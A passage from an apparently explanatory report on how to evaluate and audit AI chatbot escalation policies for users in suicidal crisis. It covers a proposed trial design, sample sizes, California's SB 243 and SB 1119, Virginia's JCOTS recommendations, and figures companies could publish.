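4. Those who haven't responded get either a message from a trained person at the company or a check-in from their trusted contact, again chosen at random.
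5. Those who have responded either return to a milder step at once or stay where they are for two weeks, which tests the way back down.

Everyone in the trial gets crisis information, and the assistant refuses to supply methods to anyone. A user who describes a plan and has the means leaves the trial, and a reviewer takes over her case. The trial should compare only options that clinicians consider acceptable but disagree about, because it would be wrong to leave someone in danger without help to create a control group, or to send police to a random half of users. An independent board should be able to stop the trial.

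These limits narrow what the trial can show. People who sign up in advance and have a trusted contact are probably less isolated than many users in crisis. The results also would not cover the most serious cases.

Sample size is the other difficulty. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two next steps, at the usual 5% significance level, if 40% of users don't respond to their first step.

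| Outcome | Rates compared | People needed for each next step | People needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to another person within a week | 30% and 40% | about 350 | about 1,800 |
| Suicide attempt, if one step halves the risk | 0.30% and 0.15% | about 15,600 | about 78,000 |
| Suicide attempt, if one step cuts the risk by a fifth | 0.30% and 0.24% | about 117,000 | about 586,000 |

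The rates are invented. Whether users talk to somebody is more practical to measure than suicide attempts, although more conversations don't guarantee fewer attempts. If half the users didn't answer the researchers' follow-up messages, the trial would need twice as many people, and the missing answers could still bias the results.

Researchers can get some evidence without randomizing anyone. If the policy sends a case to a reviewer when the estimated risk reaches 23%, they can compare users just below that threshold with users just above it. The two groups should be similar apart from the review, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the review. This works only if the software applies the threshold strictly, and it doesn't measure the review's effect on users far above the threshold.

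### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing certain replies about suicide. The reports may include nothing else, and the office will post data from them online.

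A count of referrals is nearly useless for judging an escalation policy. It rises when more users are in danger, but also when the software raises more false alarms or repeatedly shows one person the same banner. An earlier draft of California's chatbot law would have required operators to count the times they detected suicidal thoughts and the times the chatbot raised the subject itself. It also called for regular independent audits, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The final law includes neither the counts nor the audits.

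SB 1119, the 2026 law named after Adam Raine, goes further for children. Lecher reports that it requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, so some adults may also get these protections.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must have their compliance independently audited. The audit reports stay confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them starting in 2028. In a version of the bill summarized by CalMatters, the auditor had to report whether the operator had compliance policies and followed them, and certify the results under penalty of perjury. Such an audit is a serious check on whether a company followed its rules, but it doesn't show whether children were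 safer.

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission on technology. Most of the year's proposals included crisis protocols and some reporting, such as annual figures on safety and harmful incidents. JCOTS warns that vague terms in these laws will stay vague unless a technical agency interprets them and oversees audits. It suggests that Virginia require companies to report the conditions under which they make crisis referrals and any inappropriate replies to people in crisis. Those details would be far more useful than California's total.

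### What outside auditors can't see

An outside researcher can test a model's replies, but usually can't see the flags on an account, the notes carried between conversations or the reviewer's decision. Testing these with fake accounts is risky, because a convincing threat could bring police to somebody's home. The company's published results can't replace outside testing if they leave out the starting rates and the false alarms, as OpenAI's did when it tested its work on context.

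An auditor working inside the company can see more if the company keeps the right records. The lapsed PAUSE Act would have required a human moderator to document the reason for each decision after a pause, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That is a good rule for every serious step, because without a written reason an auditor can't tell whether someone carefully decided to do nothing or nobody read the case.

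Even with full access to a company's systems, an evaluator can't see what happened to a user who closed the app unless the user, a helpline or a trusted contact reports back.

### Figures a company could publish

Each figure below needs a stated denominator, such as the number of users who reached that step. The company should report distress and misuse separately and compare results across languages where the groups are large enough. It should combine or withhold very small counts, since a single police referral in a small town could identify someone.

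| Step | Useful figures |
|---|---|
| Crisis information | Users who saw it, how often each saw it, and how many reached a service |
| Direct question about safety | How often the assistant asked in dangerous test conversations and in harmless ones that resemble them |
| Misuse warning | Repeat violations within 60 days, compared with a similar group that got no warning |
| Pause or ended conversation | How long pauses lasted, how often a person joined, and how many users opened a new chat within an hour |
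| Human review | Typical and longest waiting times, and the share of flags that reviewers rejected |
| Alert to a trusted contact or parent | Alerts sent and withheld, and how many later proved mistaken |
| Police referral | Urgent and non-urgent referrals, and how many the police considered credible |
| Account limit | Limits by reason and length, and the error rate in a random sample that a second reviewer checked |
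| Stepping down | Time until ordinary treatment resumed, and the share of users who moved back up within 30 days |
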